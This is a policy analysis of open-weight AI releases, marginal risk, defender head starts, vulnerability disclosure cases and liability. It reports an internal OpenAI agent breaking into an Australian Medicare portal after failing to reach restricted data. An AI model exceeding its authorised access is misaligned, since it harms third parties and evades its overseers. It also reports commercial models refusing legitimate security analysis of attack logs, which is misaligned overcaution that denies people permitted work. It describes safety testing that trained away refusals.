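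OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss-120b with o3, a closed model that it had placed below its High level of danger. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 once, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3. Training it to hack made little difference, and it completed none of the attacks on simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either area.

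OpenAI had also filtered the training data, but with less effect than O'Brien and colleagues. It reused an older filter for weapons-related text and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss-120b did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made that cut. The two results are compatible because a model that sees half the material on a subject may still learn most of it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything. Casper and colleagues add that developers often don't disclose how much they filtered, which makes such comparisons difficult.

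The tests were unusually thorough, but they covered only the attackers OpenAI could imitate in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that someone might gain more by restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered from the training data, or by using better tools. The tests also couldn't cover training methods that hadn't been invented yet. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows how much later post-training can add.

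*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers state in advance what kind of attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skills, money and time. Readers could then at least see what a reassuring result leaves out. Attackers have effectively unlimited time to work on published weights.

Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight models need stricter limits than hosted ones. In the earlier example, a model is dangerous at 70 points, and post-training and better tools can add up to 12. A developer should therefore not publish the weights of a model that scores 58 or more, and should set the limit even lower to allow for future methods. It could host the same model if it kept the weights secure and controlled what customers could do with it.

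### The case for open weights

Published weights let people check a developer's claims without its permission. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that researchers know refusal training is shallow only because they could study open models directly. The company, which published the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026, adds that defenders can adapt open models too. The winners of a US government contest did so to find and repair software flaws.

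Privacy is another reason, since a hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers instead of sending patients' records to an AI company. The model also works without an internet connection, and speakers of a language that the big companies neglect can train it further on their own texts.

Open weights also help smaller companies compete. Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the last phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). These benefits are hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues found little direct evidence on the economic effects of advanced open models, and relied partly on a study projecting that open-source software would contribute about 2.2 per cent to countries' GDP in the long run.

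A developer can provide some of these benefits without publishing the weights, by giving selected researchers full access or letting customers fine-tune a model that stays on its servers. But the developer then decides who counts as a researcher, and it can end the service at any time. People need the weights themselves to be independent of the developer.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) treats this independence as a matter of power between countries. It cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud centres with GPUs, and that China and the United States have almost as many of them as the rest of the world combined. For much of the world, the alternative to a downloaded model is a foreign company's service.

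Gomes also argues that restricting open models may reduce safety. People who lose access to them may turn instead to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers in countries with weaker rules, where authorities can see less of what they do. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used prohibited AI tools.

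This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion outweighs the harm the restrictions prevent. Smuggling chips is much harder than downloading a file. The argument is strongest against withholding a model when similar ones are easy to get, because determined users will switch to those. It is weak when no other available model has the withheld model's most dangerous skill. Gomes directs the argument at restrictions that offer people no supervised alternative, and he would rather build safeguards into the chips that run open models. Those safeguards would take time to spread, and many older chips would lack them.

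### What a release adds to existing danger

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which makes a mistake more serious but does not make a harmless model harmful. For example, nobody can recall the LLaMA weights of 2023, but today they give an attacker little that newer models don't.

Developers often estimate a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what existing models and other technologies already allow. If criminals would do 50 units of harm with existing models and 52 with the new model as well, the marginal risk is 2. OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss-120b partly because it found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most biology tests. Thinking Machines reasoned similarly about Inkling after four outside organisations had tested the model and the company's own staff had trained away its refusals.

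The estimate of what an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. Wallace and colleagues retrained their own model, gpt-oss-120b, but not the rival open models, so they may have overestimated what it would add. But in biology they also compared it with a version of o3 that never refused, as a stand-in for what attackers might get by tricking the hosted model. Real attackers would sometimes fail or lose their accounts, so this comparison understates what the open model adds.

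Small additions also accumulate. Ten releases that each add 2 raise the harm from 50 to 70, although every developer can truthfully say its own model added little. If society would accept no more than 60, the sixth release exceeds that limit. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total risk as well.

The next developer can also compare its own model with each new one that is published. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 as the best open model at hacking, and that its safeguards did not block such work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Any developer with a slightly weaker model could now argue that publishing it would add almost nothing to what is already available.

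For a model that is ahead of its rivals, the marginal risk of publishing also depends on how soon someone else would publish an equivalent. Suppose that would happen in six months whatever the developer does, and that publishing now brings a benefit of 2 a month. Suppose it also causes harm of 4 a month for the first three months, until software makers have fixed their products, and 1 a month after that. Over the six months, the benefit is 12 and the harm is 15.

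If the developer instead gives the software makers private access and publishes after three months, the benefit over the rest of the period is 6 and the harm is 3. Waiting the full six months would avoid all the harm from this release but also forgo the benefit, for a total of 0. Delaying for three months is therefore the best choice, provided that the software makers use the time and nobody steals the weights.

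## How soon others reach the same capability

The three-month delay in that example was worthwhile because an equivalent model was six months away. If it had been one month away, the delay would have given software makers only a month with the model before criminals had an equivalent. Withholding a model keeps its capability from other people only until they get a substitute, and some get one much sooner than others.

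### Routes to a substitute

A rival needs a great deal of computing power to train a model that matches a leading one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The same training run would therefore take about 14 times as long at Horinger. But the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. If it falls 10-fold a year, then after about 14 months Horinger could train an equally capable model in the time Colossus 2 originally needed.

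Chinese developers have also used Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Moonshot AI expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips outside China, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The rule may therefore delay Chinese substitutes considerably without preventing them.

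Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, takes less computing power than developing the same capability independently. It requires only a customer's access to the stronger model, so a developer that offers such access can lose much of its lead even if it guards the weights perfectly. Outsiders can't distil a model that the developer keeps entirely to itself, and they find it harder to copy skills that the developer blocks for customers.

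On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Stricter checks on customers could delay Chinese models a great deal if the official is right, but would gain less time if distillation is only one of several factors.

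Theft is the quickest route for those capable of it, because it gives them the finished model. People without the skill to steal or train a model can wait for a foreign developer to publish one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) mentions DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025 along with six smaller versions, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights followed the hosted model by eleven days in July 2026. No American developer could have stopped either release. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for running Kimi K3, so many people who can download it can't run it.

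### How far behind open models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in its tests between January and September 2025. Commey, who reports these figures, notes that the evidence on longer attacks comes from only a handful of simulated networks. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills falls within AISI's newer range.

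The lag does not shrink steadily. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the general performance gap between open and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024. The gap between American and Chinese companies was small in March 2026, at least in a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. Anthropic's model scored 1,503 and Alibaba's scored 1,449, so people would choose the answer from Anthropic's model about 58 per cent of the time. Models with similar scores in this ranking could still differ widely in a skill such as hacking.

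Smaller models lag further. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. A state with a data centre might therefore have a substitute after six months, while a volunteer who maintains software on a home computer might wait up to a year.

Cost also determines who can use a substitute. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the 5-fold rate, the same work would cost $400 in two years.

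The rate at which prices fall varies greatly from test to test. In Epoch AI's example, the price of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier research that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. The price of a dangerous skill may therefore fall much faster or slower than the average.

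Prices can differ greatly between models available at the same time. AISI estimates that a long attempt to break into a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices for the same number of tokens. They don't account for differences in the models' success rates or include the attacker's labour.

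### Whom withholding delays

Commey uses a mathematical model to compare how long withholding a dangerous AI model delays different groups. Skilled adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for substitutes. Casual attackers would use the AI model only if it were easy to get. Defenders include the many people and organisations that maintain software.

Each group that seeks a substitute succeeds at a constant rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ. Commey's starting values are 0.95 a year for skilled adversaries and 0.70 a year for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that someone still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).

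If a group has several independent routes to a capability, the rates for those routes add up. Suppose distillation accounted for 0.40 of the adversaries' total rate of 0.95 per year. Ending distillation would reduce their rate to 0.55 and lengthen their average wait to 1.82 years. The actual delay might be longer, because some of the foreign models they could download instead are partly products of distillation.

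Releasing the AI model gives everyone the capability at once. Some people would have found a substitute anyway, so by any later date the release has made a difference only to those who would still have been waiting. If the capability is worth *q* to a group, the release adds:

Δ*C* = *q* e^(−λ*t*)

| Time since release | Added for skilled adversaries | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62 per cent of *q* | 70 per cent of *q* |
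| 1 year | 39 per cent of *q* | 50 per cent of *q* |
| 2 years | 15 per cent of *q* | 25 per cent of *q* |

If the capability is equally useful to both groups and skilled adversaries would reach it faster, defenders gain more from a release because they would have waited longer without it. Withholding it therefore favours the adversaries. The result reverses if the defenders are faster. For example, with rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, a release would add 82 per cent of the capability's value to the adversaries after a year and 22 per cent to the defenders.

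Commey also considers a state that already has a substitute. Withholding then does not limit that state but may still deprive defenders of a useful tool. A developer could justify withholding only by the other harms it prevents.

### What can reverse the ranking

The defenders' advantage after one year is small. Suppose the full capability would let defenders prevent 10 units of harm and let skilled adversaries cause 10. The release prevents about 5.0 units and causes about 3.9, a net benefit of 1.1. If the release also lets casual attackers do more than 1.1 units of harm, withholding is better.

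That could easily happen, because casual attackers usually have almost no other way to get the capability. Their λ is close to zero, so even after two years the release still adds nearly its full value for them. Irreversible losses also count against release. A 2 per cent chance that someone uses the published weights to do 100 units of lasting damage is an expected loss of 2 units, which is more than the whole benefit.

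The ranking also reverses if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence. At Commey's rates, skilled adversaries gain more from a release after one year if the capability is worth at least 1.28 times as much to them as to defenders. An attacker needs to find only one weak point, while a defender has to test a repair and get it installed everywhere.

Commey compares four policies using a score that counts benefits, harm from attacks and irreversible losses over time. Higher scores are better, and all four policies have negative scores at the starting values. Commey then tries 2,048 other combinations of thirteen inputs.

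| Policy | Score at the starting values | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3 per cent |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6 per cent |
| Hosted or restricted access | −1.459 | 18.3 per cent |
| Immediate release with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8 per cent |

Removable safeguards help in this comparison because they deter some casual attackers, though skilled adversaries can remove them. The share for restricted access rises from 2.5 per cent in the quarter of combinations with the least casual misuse to 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most.

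These shares depend on the range Commey allowed for each input, so they are not probabilities. Restricted access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones, the latter almost the same share as immediate release with safeguards. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that open release brings larger benefits, such as privacy and competition, than restricted access. If those benefits are smaller than assumed, restricted access should do better than the table suggests.

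### What nobody has measured

Commey chose the rates of 0.95 and 0.70 for illustration. No one has measured how long skilled adversaries or defenders need to get an adequate substitute. The lag between closed and open models differs from both of these times, because an adversary may steal a model before any equivalent is public, and a defender may be unable to run the equivalent once it is released.

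Researchers also lack figures for how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, how many casual attackers a release would enable, and how much useful security work additional defenders would do. No one knows how often the safeguards on hosted models hinder legitimate defenders.

Hugging Face ran into that last problem after the break-in of July 2026. Its staff wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. When they tried the leading commercial models they were paying for, the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work on their own computers with GLM-5.2, a foreign open model. One incident isn't enough to tell how common such refusals are.

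The constant rate λ is another simplification. It means a substitute is as likely to arrive in the first week as in any later week, and it leaves out single events that affect everyone at once. If a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent model, adversaries and defenders can download it on the same day. Commey also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although a weaker model might help someone find a flaw but not exploit it.

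### When giving defenders a head start works

Under a defender-first policy, selected defenders get the model before its public release. Their head start helps only if they put protections in place before the release and before skilled adversaries find a substitute. Suppose defenders finish at a rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at a rate λ, and the release comes after τ years.

The chance that defenders finish during a brief moment d*t* at time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*) d*t*, and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute then is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up all the moments between 0 and τ gives the chance that the head start works:

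*P* = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders take six months on average, μ is 2 a year. With λ at 0.95 and a head start of half a year, the first factor is 0.68 and the second is 0.77, so the chance of success is about 52 per cent.

| Average time defenders need | Head start | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 52 per cent |
| 6 months | 1 year | 64 per cent |
| 6 months | No planned release | 68 per cent |
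| 3 months | 6 months | 74 per cent |

Doubling the defenders' speed helps more than doubling the head start. A long head start does little against fast adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, and a one-year head start works only 11 per cent of the time. Commey recommends tying the public release to progress, such as tested repairs and protected systems, rather than to the calendar alone. But a developer that profits from exclusive access may be inclined to conclude that the defenders need more time.

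The answer changes if adversaries cannot get a substitute until a rival publishes one. If that happens after exactly six months, the six-month head start works 63 per cent of the time, because nobody finds a substitute early. If it happens after four months, the chance falls to 49 per cent. The range of lags in AISI's hacking tests includes both four and six months, so a lag two months shorter could make the head start more likely to fail than to succeed.

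Governments can help defenders work faster. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks reports of flaws found with AI and passes the most important ones to government and operators of critical infrastructure. The announcement included no figures on how much sooner these recipients repaired flaws.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption protects data because reading it without the key requires solving a mathematical problem that should take far too long. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government promptly. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

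Withholding is easier here than with most software flaws because a replacement already exists. Post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist future quantum computers, uses different mathematics that lacks these weaknesses. Organisations can switch to it without knowing how to attack the old systems. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and critical systems are due to finish earlier.

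The companies have no planned date for publishing the methods, so the chance of success is μ / (μ + λ). If adversaries find the weaknesses at Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, an organisation that needs six months on average has a 68 per cent chance of switching in time, and one that needs three years has a 26 per cent chance. Keeping the methods secret could therefore give a large technology company enough time to switch, but not a small hospital.

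The true rate for adversaries might be higher. Two companies reached these findings separately, so reaching them does not depend on one laboratory's secret insight. But both companies have some of the world's best models, so their success is weaker evidence of what a group with less capable models could do. Without the dates of discovery, outsiders cannot tell how much time separated the two companies.

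The switch also comes too late for some data. The US National Security Agency warned in an advisory of 2 December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). New encryption protects messages sent after the switch, but not copies an adversary already has. It may be too late to protect a copied diplomatic cable that must stay secret for twenty years, but changing a copied password next month would still protect the account.

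Telling the public that a weakness exists speeds up the defenders, but adversaries also learn that it is worth searching for. Commey's model leaves out this effect on adversaries. The warnings were also confusing. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the NSA called for encryption to be replaced faster, starting immediately, on the same day that it and two other US government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, because replacing encryption takes a long time, but even security experts struggled to judge the danger.

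As of 5 December, nobody had publicly reported an attack that used these weaknesses. The weaknesses may have stayed secret, but a spy agency that had found them would keep quiet about it.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

The Next Web reported that security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers. Both could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the dates for one of them.

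| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | The PHP team opens a private report on the flaw |
| 25 September | Developers propose a repair |
| 17 October | The first known attempts at an attack |
| 18 October | Developers finish the repair |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks |
| 21 October | The PHP team publishes the repair, a day earlier than planned |

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to four days before ordinary website operators could install the repair. By Commey's definition, the head start had failed for those operators before the leak. The attacker may have found the flaws independently or learned of them from an earlier leak that nobody noticed.

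Keeping the flaws secret was still worthwhile because it limited the known attacks to a few attempts while the developers worked on a fix. Arghire reports mass activity soon after the fix came out. Five days later, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) found no reports of mass break-ins.

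Much of the delay was on the defenders' side. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, said a shortage of specialists and the need for consensus had slowed work on one flaw for months (EconoTimes, *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak*, 2026). A small group of maintainers had known of a bug behind the attack two years earlier (Ferreira, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, 2026). The repair was also unusually large, changing 390 files.

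A published patch does not protect anyone until operators install it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had arrived. Using AI to find flaws faster does not shorten any of these steps.

Commey's model leaves out leaks by the people who receive early access. Leaks give adversaries another route to the capability, so the leak rate adds to λ. At a rate of one leak a year, the chance that the six-month head start works falls from 52 to 44 per cent. Giving more defenders early access protects more systems but makes a leak more likely. The PHP team had to warn people before the release so that they could prepare, and several of those people told others.

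Defenders had no head start on a related flaw. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone published the flaw on 23 October, two days after the first repairs, and that the PHP team was still preparing a repair on 19 November. By then, attackers had known about it for at least 27 days.

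## Penalties, liability and recall after the event

Once attackers have used a flaw or a model has done damage, a government can still punish whoever is responsible, make them compensate the victims or order the model off the market. This post hoc enforcement can also prevent harm, because a developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid one. The developer has to expect this while it is still deciding how careful to be, so the government has to establish the threat of a penalty much earlier than it has to impose one.

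### When to rely on liability

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared legal liability with safety rules imposed in advance and based the choice between them on four considerations.

- If companies understand the risks better than the government does, liability is better, because it lets them choose their own precautions.
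- If companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, rules are better.
- If victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because they cannot tell who harmed them, rules are better.
- Liability may cost less to run, because courts act only when someone has suffered harm, while inspectors have to check everybody.

The saving in the last case can be small. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

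Shavell concluded that courts should deal with most ordinary accidents, and that regulators should directly limit serious hazards to health and the environment. AI causes harms of both kinds. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer knows whom to blame and the company can pay, but after a catastrophe the victims may not know who is responsible, and the company may be unable to pay.

### Why a firm may refuse a worthwhile precaution

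Suppose a firm's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution that costs $0.3 billion would remove the risk. Society gains from the precaution, which prevents an expected loss of $1 billion. But the firm is what lawyers call judgment-proof, because it has assets of only $10 billion and no court can collect more than that. The precaution reduces the firm's expected liability by only 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $0.1 billion, so the firm declines it.

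*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the general formula. A firm expects to pay

*p* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *p* is the chance of an accident, *q* the chance that the victims sue successfully, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The last term is whichever of *h* and *y* is smaller.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a successful suit | Firm's expected payment | Does it buy the precaution? |
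|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100 per cent | $0.1 billion | No |
| $40 billion | 100 per cent | $0.4 billion | Yes |
| $40 billion | 50 per cent | $0.2 billion | No |
| $100 billion | 20 per cent | $0.2 billion | No |

Courts can try to make up for cases that are never brought or won by awarding more than the harm. If only one victim in five sues successfully, awards of five times the harm would restore full deterrence, as long as the firm can pay. The firm in the last row already loses everything when it loses a case, so a larger award makes no difference to it. But a firm with $200 billion would expect to pay $0.4 billion instead of $0.2 billion, and would buy the precaution.

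Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion claim, but many AI startups could not. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay depended on whether investors would give them more money after a disaster. Those judgements rest on mid-2025 finances, and the industry has grown quickly since. But some disasters would bankrupt any company. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put the health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, points out in Noema that if an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it might be.

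In Shavell's model, liability and rules can also complement each other. A regulator that cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. If the dangerous firms also fear lawsuits, they will do more than the standard requires, and the regulator can relax it. But if firms could pay for only a small part of the harm, or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing to the rules. This probably applies to the worst AI disasters.

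### Harm beyond the reach of courts

More money would not solve every problem. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer, so the victim of an attack may never learn which model the attacker used. Liability also fails when a harm has too many causes. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) imagines a developer that publishes details of its training methods. This helps rivals catch up, so the leading companies hurry and take less care. If one of them then causes an accident, no court could reasonably hold the first developer responsible.

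A foreign developer may have no assets in the country where it did the harm. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts in a companion essay that the United States and China would agree to one. Governments can often exempt themselves from lawsuits, and even when they pay, officials worry more about politics than about damages. In the most extreme case, the harm stops the courts from functioning, so a developer has no reason to fear a lawsuit over it.

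### What each remedy can undo

Even a successful penalty does not always stop the harm from continuing.

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a hosted model | Use by customers | The weights, and perhaps the developer's own use |
| Deleting data | Use of that data in future models | What existing models have already learned from it |
| Deleting a model | Use of the copies that the owner destroys | Other copies, and the knowledge of how to train it again |
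| Recalling published weights | Downloads from websites that cooperate | Copies that people have already saved |

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. In a 2021 settlement it agreed to delete the models it had built from users' pictures, along with the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had improperly collected from children.

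Orders to delete models take away what a company gained by breaking the law, so they can deter others even when victims could not prove a financial loss. They work best when the company holds every copy and fears punishment for lying about destroying them. In Everalbum's case, the FTC objected to how the company had obtained its models, and deleting them largely fixed that problem. A model skilled at hacking is dangerous because of what it can do, and one company deleting it does not reduce the danger if thieves or rivals have models with the same skill.

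The threat of deletion could still make developers more careful, since a leading model may be worth billions. But a regulator may hesitate to destroy something so valuable, and developers know this.

### The European Union's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also takes back or disables what customers already have. A developer that hosts its model can do both by blocking users in Europe. Neither measure would remove weights that people have already downloaded.

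On 11 September 2026, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could now recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of mid-September, the Commission had not ordered a recall, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and Astra. In August, the Commission had requested information from more than 30 developers, mainly ones with which it had no informal contact.

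Before ordering a measure, the Commission usually holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding. It can also fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even before any accident occurs. However, a recall would apply only in the EU, and the developer could still sell the model elsewhere and use it for research.

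### What American states require

American states have concentrated on obtaining information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including regularly sending the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

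New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but rises to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing California's law.

A fine for breaking a rule has an advantage over damages, because the government can collect it without waiting for a disaster. The firm with $10 billion would buy the $0.3 billion precaution if skipping it were certain to bring a fine of $0.4 billion, which it could easily pay. A fine of $1 million would not change its decision, because the precaution costs 300 times as much. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover is more than $0.3 billion for any company with a turnover above $10 billion, although the Commission would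 first have to discover the violation.

The state laws are therefore more useful for the information they reveal than for their fines. *Trust but Verify* similarly describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It adds that California still has to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

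| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get restricted data from another agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing billions of earlier runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security warnings at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
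| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |

The agent obtained public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

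The known damage was small, but the flaw let anyone send commands to the server without a password. Services Australia had no warning of the flaw for 83 days, and other attackers could have used it during that time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*).

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have brought the warning forward by two weeks, and New York's 72-hour deadline by 26 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. California's law, SB 53, probably would not have applied, because its definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Reports under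 SB 53 also go to California, not to the country whose server has the flaw.

The breach also shows how low the chance of a successful lawsuit can be. The Australian government found out because OpenAI told it. Similarly, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (quoted in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*).

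Higher penalties can make this worse by giving developers a reason to stay silent. If outsiders discover only one in five unreported incidents, a developer will save money by hiding them unless the penalty for a hidden incident is more than five times the penalty for a reported one. Trout and colleagues warn that companies facing lawsuits may consult lawyers before safety engineers and hide what their investigations find. They recommend changing the rules on liability and evidence so that companies are not penalised for learning from accidents.

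### Thalidomide on both sides of the Atlantic

Drug regulation lets us compare acting after a product injures people with reviewing it before it is sold. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Companies sold it in more than 40 countries before physicians linked it to children born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, about 5,000 of them in West Germany. Many of the children died soon after birth.

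In the United States, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug in September 1960. Under the law at the time, it could begin selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, found the evidence of safety inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, which delayed the deadline each time. After reading a report of nerve damage in British patients, she also asked for proof that the drug was safe during pregnancy. The company withdrew its application in March 1962.

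The United States recorded 17 children with such injuries. It had more than three times West Germany's population, so the same rate of injury would have meant roughly 16,000, though American doctors might have prescribed the drug less often. Some of the mothers had obtained it abroad. Others received it through the company's trial, in which more than 1,000 American doctors handed out tablets before the drug had approval. A review before sale did not protect those patients, just as a review before an AI model's release does not cover its internal use.

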